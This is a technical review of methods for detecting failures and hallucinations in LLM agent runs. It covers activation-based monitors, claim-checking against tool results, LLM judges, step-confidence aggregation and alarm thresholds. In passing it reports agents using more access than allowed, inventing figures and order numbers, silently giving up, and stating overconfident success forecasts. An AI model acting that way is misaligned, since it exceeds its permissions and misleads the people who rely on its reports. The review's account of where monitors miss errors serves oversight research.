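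The second study also tested whether six correct answers indicate knowledge. The group shifted the model's activations towards their average for correct answers and away from their average for hallucinations. This adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right one. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions that the model had failed all six times. The difference supports treating six correct answers as a sign of knowledge, though the model could evidently produce some of the answers classed as unknown.

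A confident error is equally hard to detect whether or not the model knew the answer, so the distinction doesn't matter to an operator. The figures from both studies leave out confident errors on questions the model always gets wrong. *HACK* calls these "uninformed guesses" and does not measure how common they are.

### Errors that resemble recall

A wrong answer can come from the same process as a right one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The two names often appear together in the model's training data, and the same association would correctly complete a sentence about where Obama studied. A model asked for the birthplace of someone it has no information about has no such association to use and has to guess.

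To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error counted as association-driven. By this test, 1,406 of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors were association-driven. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

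| Signal | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| How well known the subject is | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Token probability does not help detect association-driven errors. An average over all errors hides this, because they make up only 16% of errors in the natural mixture, and the overall AUROC would still be about 0.80. Their share is higher for famous subjects. In the most popular third of the scale, Cheang and colleagues found that 14% of answers were association-driven errors and 34% were other errors, which puts the association-driven share at about 29% of errors. If the AUROCs in the table also hold for these subjects, the overall AUROC would drop to 0.75, and detection would be worst on the subjects that people probably ask about most.

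These are single factual completions by small open models. An agent could make an association-driven error by calling a tool with the setting that most users choose when the customer wanted something else.

### What the agent does and what it asserts

Dubey's monitor, which accumulates prediction errors over a run, caught unusual actions much more often than false statements. The evidence comes from a collection of 1,000 runs that Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ATBench*. Language models generated the runs, including the tools' replies, and human reviewers then checked every label. Each of the 497 unsafe runs has one of 14 failure modes as its main label.

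On the 604 runs with at least four steps, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 50.8% of those with over-privileged actions, in which the agent uses more access than it should, and 47.3% of those in which the agent relied on unvalidated tool output. It caught 3.8% of those with inaccurate information.

The last figure probably reflects very few runs. If about half of the 604 were unsafe, each failure mode would have around 20 on average, and one detection in 26 runs would give 3.8%. The labels are also hard to assign. GPT-5.4 classified whole runs as safe or unsafe with 73.7% accuracy, but it named the right failure mode for only 13.5% of the unsafe ones. Still, the gap between about half and almost none is large, and the monitor's inputs explain it, because writing $400 instead of $40 barely changes any of them.

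Failures that Dubey had not injected were even harder to detect. Thirty runs at a temperature of 0.9 produced 11 such failures. In seven the agent silently gave up, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed unsupported material into retrieved text. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. The AUROC for all 11 failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the version of the monitor.

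These samples are too small for precise estimates. Detecting one of three inventions is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. An AUROC based on 11 failures and 19 successes has a standard error of about 0.11, so even 0.31 is not clearly different from the 0.5 expected from guessing. The false alarms are more informative. Even with a reference fitted to runs at the same temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs. Flagging runs at random at that rate would catch at least one of three inventions 74% of the time.

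Dubey then planned a larger test and decided in advance that it would need at least ten hallucinations. The 55 new runs produced only two, too few to show whether the monitor detects them. Across 175 runs without injected failures, nine contained a hallucination. At that rate, a developer would need hundreds of runs to evaluate a hallucination detector.

A simple check caught all seven silent failures with no false alarms in the 30 runs. It takes a few lines of code and tests whether the last step is empty or is a tool call with no message after it.

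### Checking claims against evidence

The rival view is that a detector should compare an agent's claims with the evidence for them, regardless of whether the claims are unusual. This is easier for an agent run than for a chat, because the log contains the tool results the agent received.

Dubey's main check applies to runs that end in a total. Suppose an agent plans a trip, and its tools return prices of $420 for a hotel, $95 for a train and $30 for a museum. If the agent reports a total of $555, the check adds the three results, gets $545 and flags the run. It needs no reference set or threshold. A second check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires, which catches an agent that never looked up the train price.

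The table compares these checks with the monitor. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the first set of runs, so the new runs in the last row are a fairer test of them.

| Runs | Failures caught by recomputing totals | Failures caught with both checks | Failures caught by the monitor | False alarms, checks | False alarms, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
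| Temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| New runs | 54% | 93% | – | 0 of 64 | – |

At the lower temperature, recomputing the total caught about as many failures as the monitor did, but the monitor also flagged 17% of the good runs. Recomputing the total raised no false alarms in 64 runs, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The same checks also caught all 110 failures by an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. They raised no false alarms there either, but that agent had only ten good runs, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

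The check works best on arithmetic. In the new runs, it caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight hallucinations. When Dubey provoked agents into inventing figures, the checks caught all 26 hallucinations. A narrower tool, which requires every amount of money to match a tool result or a combination of tool results, caught six of 11 invented inputs. Some of the inputs it missed may have matched a combination by accident, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty prices, for example, have 190 pairwise sums.

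Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step. It cannot catch a wrong value in the right format. If the hotel tool returns $240 instead of $420, recomputing the total will repeat the error, and only a second source of prices would reveal it.

These checks work only where a developer can specify in advance what a correct run has to match. Invoices, expense claims and stock counts fit well, as do tasks with a fixed list of required lookups. Some customer-service rules also fit. For example, a rule that an agent may use only order numbers that appear earlier in the run would have stopped the τ-bench agent that invented #W0000000. But no formula determines whether a summary is fair or whether transferring a customer to a human was right, so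 a person or another model has to check those against the evidence.

An agent can also learn what to fix from a failed check, which it can't do from an anomaly score. Dubey returned 55 wrong runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right number, fixed 45%. This feedback raised the success rate over all 120 runs in the test from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run.

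### A judge and a monitor miss different errors

A language model acting as a judge can check claims that no formula covers, but it also misses some errors. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every goal drift but missed most cases of corrupted context. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same runs. The judge can compare the agent's current activity with the task, but it may accept a corrupted document as genuine. The monitor does not understand the task, but it can detect garbled text because such text differs from what it usually processes.

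Running the monitor on every step and the judge only on the steps it flags would cost less than running both on every step, but it would lose correct detections from both. The judge would dismiss most of the monitor's correct alarms about corrupted context, and would never see the drifts that the monitor missed. In Dubey's simulation of this design, a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures kept 82% of the detections it would have made by reading every step. The real judge caught 55% of failures when measured on 161 prompts, and using that rate in the simulation lowered the share to 43%. Letting the monitor and the judge raise alarms independently avoids these losses, but their false alarms add up and the judge has to read far more steps.

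### Whether internal states reveal more than the text

Defenders of white-box detection reply that an error can look normal in the text and still leave a trace in the model's activations. The activation distance used by Naagarajan and Streif supports this only weakly, since it ranked silent failures modestly better than chance. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026), a Samsung Research America study of invented details in tool calls, offers stronger support.

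In one set of experiments, a language model played a customer who gradually revealed a request, while a hidden checklist recorded which details the customer had given. Suppose the customer says only "I want to fly to Sydney", and the agent books a flight from Melbourne on 26 March. The agent has hallucinated the departure city and the date, even if it guessed both correctly.

The Latent Critic is a detector made of a small set of extra weights that processes the same tokens as the agent's model without changing the agent's output. After each tool call, it generates a short verdict, such as "ungrounded: date". It was trained on 16,000 labelled calls, so it is a classifier rather than an anomaly score. The table gives its AUROCs for detecting invented details in Qwen3-4B's tool calls, first on tasks like those in training and then on ToolAlpaca, a different benchmark.

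| Signal | Similar tasks | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Whether the value appears in the conversation | 0.670 | 0.731 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Fine-tuned judge reading the text | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |

The entropy scores do badly because the model often invents a date with high probability and chooses the same one when sampled again. On ToolAlpaca, a simple search for the value in the conversation beat the two entropy scores and the linear classifier. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the similar tasks, the Latent Critic caught 38.7% of the invented details, the judge 28.3% and the linear classifier 3.8%.

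The judge's result complicates the argument for internal states. The judge is a model of about the same size, trained on the same examples, but it had no access to the agent's activations. A detector trained to compare the call with the conversation could therefore find most of the evidence in the text. With a second agent, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the two were almost equal on ToolAlpaca, at 0.649 for the Latent Critic and 0.630 for the judge. The Latent Critic's clearest practical advantage is speed. In one test, it added 58 milliseconds to a call, while the judge added 884.

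When the Latent Critic blocked a call and named the invented detail, the agent recovered in 37% of cases, for example by asking the customer for the date. With only a general message that the call contained a hallucination, the agent recovered in 24%. The customers were simulated, though, and a single person verified the test labels.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations to detect wrong tools and bad parameters as the agent generates the call, with up to 86.4% accuracy. Both studies concern mistakes that the model could in principle recognise from its own input, which includes the conversation and the tool descriptions. Judging whether a claim is true of the outside world is a different task, and the activation classifiers that Cheang and colleagues tested had AUROCs of only 0.57 to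 0.69 on association-driven errors.

Activations may also add little information beyond what is already in the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a classifier from the answer's text, its token scores, its agreement with other samples and the prompt, then added activations. On open-ended questions about cybersecurity, where the error was an identifier that does not exist, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. There was little room for improvement, because the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though the gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the first classifier also had the full response.

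*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit. Activations improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over prompt features, which was within the noise. The paper contrasts this with refusal, which the model's own computation determines, so the activations must encode it. They need not encode whether an answer matches the world. An invented flight date leaves a trace because the model can compare it with the conversation. Detecting a wrong birthplace that the model strongly associates with the person requires evidence from outside the model.

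## Whether scores made for single answers work on long runs

Perplexity and stated confidence each describe one piece of text. A twenty-step run produces twenty such scores, which a developer has to combine into one number to judge whether the whole run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif used the score of the most unusual step, while Dubey's monitor added up small deviations. With confidence scores, the way they are combined can matter more than the scores themselves.

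### Turning many step scores into one

If a model's confidence in five successive steps is 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the common rules for combining these values give very different scores for the run.

| Rule | Score for the run | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.79 | all steps matter equally, and good steps make up for a bad one |
| Minimum | 0.40 | one bad step ruins the run |
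| First step | 0.90 | an early misunderstanding decides the outcome |
| Last step | 0.95 | the final action reflects everything before it |
| Product | 0.25 | every step has to succeed, and steps fail independently |

The rules also respond differently to length. Adding a sixth step with a confidence of 0.90 raises the mean to 0.81, leaves the minimum at 0.40 and lowers the product to 0.22. The choice of rule alone can therefore make a long run look better or worse than a short one. The right rule also depends on the task. The minimum suits an agent that can issue an irreversible refund, but it is too strict for a research agent that can recover from a bad search by running a better one.

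### Why correct step probabilities are not enough

When the step scores are probabilities, their product can be far from the run's probability of success even if every score is correct. An agent might need ten steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, so that a confidence of 90% at every step is perfectly calibrated. If the steps fail independently, the run succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If they all depend on one login that works 90% of the time, they succeed or fail together, and the run succeeds 90% of the time. If exactly one step fails in every run, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, the run never succeeds.

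Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general result for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 0.9, the chance is 0.81 if the correlation is zero and 0.855 if it is 0.5.

The product is exact if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier ones did. In the login case, the factors are 0.9 for the first step and 1 for each of the other nine. In the case with exactly one failure, they are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 0. But a developer rarely knows these conditional chances, and estimating them takes many labelled runs. In this calculation, any failed step also means a failed run, which is wrong for agents that can retry.

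Lin and colleagues tested how strongly steps depend on one another by running an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household with a built-in planner that measures how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as bad if it increased that distance. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the measured chance of getting that far without a bad step was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the two figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Assuming independence underestimated the chance of avoiding bad steps because successes clustered in the same runs.

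Errors in the step probabilities can distort the estimate for a whole run more than dependence between steps does. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of ten steps but is right only 85% of the time, the product is about 60%, while the true chance that all ten are right is about 20% if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions, and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains when the single-question probabilities were multiplied. In the one condition with measurable dependence between answers, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of dependence.

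### Uncertainty over a whole run

Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a run as a sum that covers the agent and everything it interacts with:

$$U(\text{run})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\big]$$

$A_i$ is the agent's action at step *i*, and $O_i$ is what the agent observes afterwards, such as a customer's reply or a tool result. $E_i$ is the state of the environment, including the conversation so far and the database. The first term covers the task and the customer's opening request, which may be ambiguous.

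Most existing methods drop the opening term and the observations and keep only the uncertainty of the actions. Some sum this uncertainty over the actions, while others take its maximum or a weighted average. The last-step rule is a weighted average with all the weight on the final action. In this formulation, these methods are all simplified versions of the same quantity.

The observations are hard to include in a score because the agent's model did not generate them. Oh and colleagues used the agent's own token probabilities to measure how surprising a simulated customer's messages were. The results differed markedly from those based on the probabilities of the model that wrote the messages.

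The sum is also limited as a warning signal because entropy is never negative, so the sum cannot fall during a run, even when the agent asks a clarifying question and the reply makes clear what the customer wants. Oh and colleagues argue that a useful measure must account for such gains in information, but they leave how to do so as an open problem.

Their own test used a simplified version, the average over the agent's actions, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. For GPT-4.1, token surprisal had an AUROC of 0.597 on retail tasks and 0.624 on telecom tasks, while stated confidence had 0.575 and 0.685. For Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks, token surprisal had 0.469 and stated confidence 0.523. Its telecom results are not very informative, because the agent succeeded on 96.5% of the 114 tasks, leaving only about four failures. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed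 runs than near the end of successful ones. An agent that has settled on the wrong repair may write its closing message with little uncertainty.

### Weighting steps by how far the agent has strayed

One way to improve on a plain average is to give more weight to steps where the agent seems to be off course. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps as

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

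where $U_i$ is the average token surprisal of step *i* and $W_i$ is its weight. This is a root mean square, which emphasises large values more than a mean does and less than a maximum. Suppose three steps have surprisals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. With equal weights of 1, the run scores 0.40. Doubling the weight of the second step raises the score to 0.72, while doubling the weight of the first raises it only to 0.45.

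The weight increases with the distance between the run so far and the original question, and with the distance between an action and the observation that follows it. In the learned version, a hidden Markov model trained on human-labelled runs uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over agents built on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. HotpotQA questions need facts from several documents, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions whose intermediate steps are not stated.

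| Question set | One step only | Root mean square, equal weights | SAUP, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.690 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| MMLU | 0.580 | 0.617 | 0.644 |
| StrategyQA | 0.607 | 0.645 | 0.793 |

Including every step added about 0.04 to 0.05. The weights added about 0.03 on the first two question sets and much more on StrategyQA, though they slightly worsened the result for GPT-4o on HotpotQA (0.778 against 0.782). Labels contributed little to the gain on StrategyQA, where the raw distances averaged 0.790, almost as good as the learned weights. Zhao and colleagues did not compare SAUP with a score based on the distances alone. An agent that drifts far from the question may be more likely to fail whatever its token probabilities, so the gain does not show that uncertainty accumulates the way the formula describes.

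According to Bouchard and Chauhan, UProp, a 2025 method, splits a decision's uncertainty into a part from the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier steps. It estimates the inherited part with pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability that two events occur together with what that probability would be if they were independent. UProp needs several sampled paths, so it takes more computation than SAUP.

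### Passing risk along a graph

SAUP treats a run as a sequence, but a step may depend on something that happened much earlier. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) turn the run into a graph. Their method, RUPA, links each step to earlier events that it repeats, continues or responds to. The weight of a link from event *i* to step *t* is

$$w_{it}=\rho_{it}\,r_{it}\,\delta^{\,\text{age}-1}$$

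where $\rho_{it}$ is the reliability of that type of link, $r_{it}$ is its strength and $\delta$ is 0.8, so older events count for less. Leaving out a term for distance from the goal, the risk that reaches step *t* is the weighted average

$$G_t=\frac{\sum_i w_{it}P_i}{\sum_i w_{it}}$$

where $P_i$ is the risk stored at event *i*. The score of the step is then

$$R_t=U_t+0.7\,G_t+0.3\,m_t$$

where $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty and $m_t$ is a running average of past risk.

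Suppose the previous step has a risk of 0.2 and a failed tool call three steps back has a risk of 0.9. A link to the previous step has a strength of 0.35, and a link to error feedback has a strength of 0.85. If both types of link are equally reliable, the weights are 0.35 and 0.54, and the risk passed on is 0.63. If age alone determined the weights, the risk passed on would be 0.47, because the more recent step would count for more.

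The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (research questions). Tracer is another method that combines signals from across a run.

| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | Tracer | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.780 |
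| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA has the highest average for each of the six models, 0.010 to 0.048 above the next-best method. The differences between models are much larger. Even plain entropy does better on Gemma 4 31B than RUPA does on any model outside the Gemma family. RUPA also does worse than other methods on some individual tests. For GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA scored 0.577.

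The links contribute something, since replacing them with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681 with MiniMax-M2.7. But as written, the formula also makes the score grow as the run gets longer. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.1 and links only to the step before it, the first three steps score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29. Part of RUPA's success may therefore come from run length, and the main comparison has no baseline that only counts steps.

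Ma and colleagues also used the score to guide agents as they worked. At each step, the agent sampled several actions and took the one with the lowest risk. On Terminal-Bench 2, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% with random choice to 21.3%, compared with 14.1% when it chose by entropy. MiniMax-M2.7's rate rose from 22.5% to 27.0%.

### Three families of scores on the same runs

Bouchard and Chauhan tested token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement between runs under the same conditions, comparing how well each predicted whether an agent's main run on a task succeeded. They measured agreement using three reruns of each task. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 from BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark, and 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench.

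The agents wrote their tool calls as ordinary text so that the token probabilities were visible. Many deployed agents use a provider's built-in tool calling, which may not return these probabilities.

The three token-probability scores were the probability of the whole action, its average per token, and a measure based on entropy. With four combining rules, five models and four datasets, they gave 240 results, of which 91 fell below 0.5. Most of those 91 could be noise, but 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, when chance alone would produce about six. In those 21 cases, the agent tended to fail more often on runs where it was more confident.

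Changing only the combining rule or only the task could reverse a result. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the whole action had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the steps and 0.228 when taken from the first step. For GPT-4o-mini, the minimum of the per-token score had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. A developer who chose that rule based on retail runs and then used it for telecom would send the wrong runs to reviewers first.

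The next table takes the best score in each family for each pairing of model and dataset, then averages over the pairings.

| Family | Scores to choose from | Extra work per task | Mean of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | none | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | one model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between actions | 4 | three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 1 | three runs and six small comparisons | 0.603 |
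| Judged agreement between outcomes | 1 | three runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

A developer has to choose a score before knowing which will perform best, so picking the best one after seeing the results overstates the performance of every family with more than one score, especially token probabilities. If twelve scores were useless and independent, and each AUROC had a standard error of 0.05, the best of them would still average about 0.58. The twelve real scores are related, so the effect is probably smaller, but the observed 0.628 is not much higher than 0.58.

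The intervals are also too wide to settle most rankings. Their typical half-width was 0.10 for datasets with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and 0.17 for the others. On airline tasks, the best agreement measure beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

Self-assessment did best on BFCL-v4, where P(True) had AUROCs between 0.746 and 0.852. On airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.225 to 0.659. The agent's ability does not explain this spread, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.356 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.659 for MiniMax-M3.

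Agreement between runs works poorly when an agent keeps failing in the same way. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs in which only one succeeded, and 40% of pairs in which both failed. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so both runs failed in most of its pairs, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.342.

### Counting turns

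Bouchard and Chauhan also tested two heuristics that need no model, counting the turns the agent took and counting the tools it called, and treated fewer as better. Averaging the published results over the fifteen pairings of model and τ²-bench dataset allows a fairer comparison, because each row uses the same score for every pairing.

| Score | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC on τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
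| Weighted propagation modelled on SAUP, best version | none | 0.43 |
| Probability of the last action | none | 0.53 |
| P(True) | one model call | 0.59 |
| Number of tool calls | none | 0.63 |
| Number of turns | none | 0.66 |
| Judged agreement between outcomes | three runs and three judge calls | 0.68 |

Counting turns did better than P(True) and came close to a method that roughly quadruples the cost of a task. The gap of 0.02 between the last two rows is well within the noise. Like other length heuristics, though, turn count works poorly when successful runs are longer, as they were for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where the AUROC was 0.40.

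The propagation result is not a fair test of SAUP, because Bouchard and Chauhan had no separate reasoning text and no labels for training the weights. They describe their versions as adaptations. Still, the weights made almost no difference in these runs, since equal weights also averaged 0.43. Ma and colleagues tested SAUP on τ²-bench with six other models and got AUROCs from 0.512 to 0.833, so the result depends heavily on the model and the implementation.

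### Confidence while the run is under way

During a run, a monitor can count the steps so far but can't use the total number of turns, which is known only at the end. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence adds any information to the step count. At every step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The baseline was a logistic regression that predicted success from the step number alone.

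Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. In ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed success rate.

| Model and task | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, product of step confidences | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, stated forecast | Calibration error, step number |
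|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On the long ALFWorld runs, the step number predicted the outcome better than the stated forecast did on both measures. Successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 will probably fail. The step number's advantage comes from comparing forecasts made at different steps, so it would not help a reviewer choose between two agents that are both at step 20.

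The fourth model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model when Lin and colleagues tested it in August 2026. It got 71.7% of the same HotpotQA questions right, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248. Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495. The runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the test gives little evidence of how a frontier model's confidence behaves over 50 steps.

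### Overconfidence that an average hides

An average over all steps can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of success equally often early and late in its runs. If 80% of runs succeed after the early forecasts and 60% after the late ones, the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But the late forecasts, which someone might use to decide whether to stop the agent, are too high.

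Qwen2.5-32B showed this pattern on HotpotQA. Its forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early and 83 points late. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident at every step, and more so at later steps, although only 13 of its forecasts came from late steps.

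Recalibrating the pooled forecasts did not solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, it cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, it brought the error below 0.001 by moving nearly every forecast to about 11%, the average success rate across all steps where the agent had made a forecast. The recalibrated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, so they were useless for finding failures.

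The ALFWorld runs also show how early a warning would have to come. In runs with a bad step, the first bad step occurred on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both agents stated about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% and 8% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. A warning based on a high step number would come after the agent had already used most of the steps it would need to recover.

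## Whether an alarm threshold keeps its meaning in use

A developer turns a score into an alarm by choosing a threshold, usually based on how many false alarms are acceptable. The developer sets the threshold using old runs but applies it to new ones, so the false alarm rate will stay as expected only if the new runs resemble the old ones.

### Setting a threshold from good runs

Naagarajan and Streif set the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores of good runs to limit false alarms to about 10%. In general, a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$ corresponds to the $1-\alpha$ quantile of those scores.

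A conformal p-value makes the same idea exact for a reference set of any size. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it for anomaly detection in general. If higher scores are more unusual, the p-value of a new run with score *s* is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of *n* good runs. If 4 of 99 good runs score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. The detector flags the run if *p* is at most $\alpha$. A new good run from the same source as the reference is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it lands in the top ten 10% of the time. This holds for any score, however poor, but it says nothing about how many failures the detector catches.

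The threshold should be set using good runs that were not used to fit the score. Naagarajan and Streif's written procedure uses the same runs to calculate the mean, the spread and the threshold. Those runs tend to score lower than new good runs would, so the threshold is probably too low and more than 10% of new good runs will exceed it. Dubey's monitor avoids this by using a separate group of good runs to set the threshold.

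Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, and a developer has just one. With 21 good runs, the number in Naagarajan and Streif's early collection, a 10% limit on false alarms means flagging every run that scores above the second-highest of them. The false-alarm rate then averages 9% across reference sets, but about one set in 17 gives a rate above 20%.

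Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, offer a stronger guarantee. They choose the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$, which requires at least

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

good runs. For a 10% limit with 95% confidence, that is 29 runs, and for a 1% limit it is 299. With fewer, their procedure sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. They apply it to the highest score in each run, so the limit covers the whole run and not each step separately.

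A threshold on a model's stated probability of success does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues tested two tool-calling agents, Aviary and Octotools, with Claude Haiku 3.5 scoring each step. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a specially trained scoring model. One rule flags a run as soon as its score falls below 0.4, which is meant to flag at most 40% of successful runs. On HotpotQA, it flagged 60% of successful runs and caught 84% of failures. Setting the threshold from successful runs cut false alarms to 12%, but the rule then caught 36% of failures.

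The full version of E-valuator did better, with 31% false alarms and 78% detection. It replaces the latest score with a ratio that measures how much more probable the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one:

$$M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $g_t$ is a classifier's estimate of the chance of success after step *t*, and $\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs. If 70% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 40% chance, the ratio is 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5. However, training the classifier takes a few hundred labelled runs, including failures as well as successes.

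### When failures are rare

Even a threshold that keeps its false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi_f$ of runs fail, the precision of the alerts is

$$\frac{\text{detection rate}\times\pi_f}{\text{detection rate}\times\pi_f+\text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\pi_f)}$$

Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector caught 63.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures at a 10% false-alarm rate, and 57.6% at 5%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 runs.

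| Failures | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 32 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 5% | 29 | 48 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 99 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 50 | 0.10 |

Precision on the test runs was 0.98, but only because 144 of the 165 runs had failed, and an agent with that failure rate would not be in use. The table also implies that alerts become less reliable as the agent improves, even if the detector stays the same.

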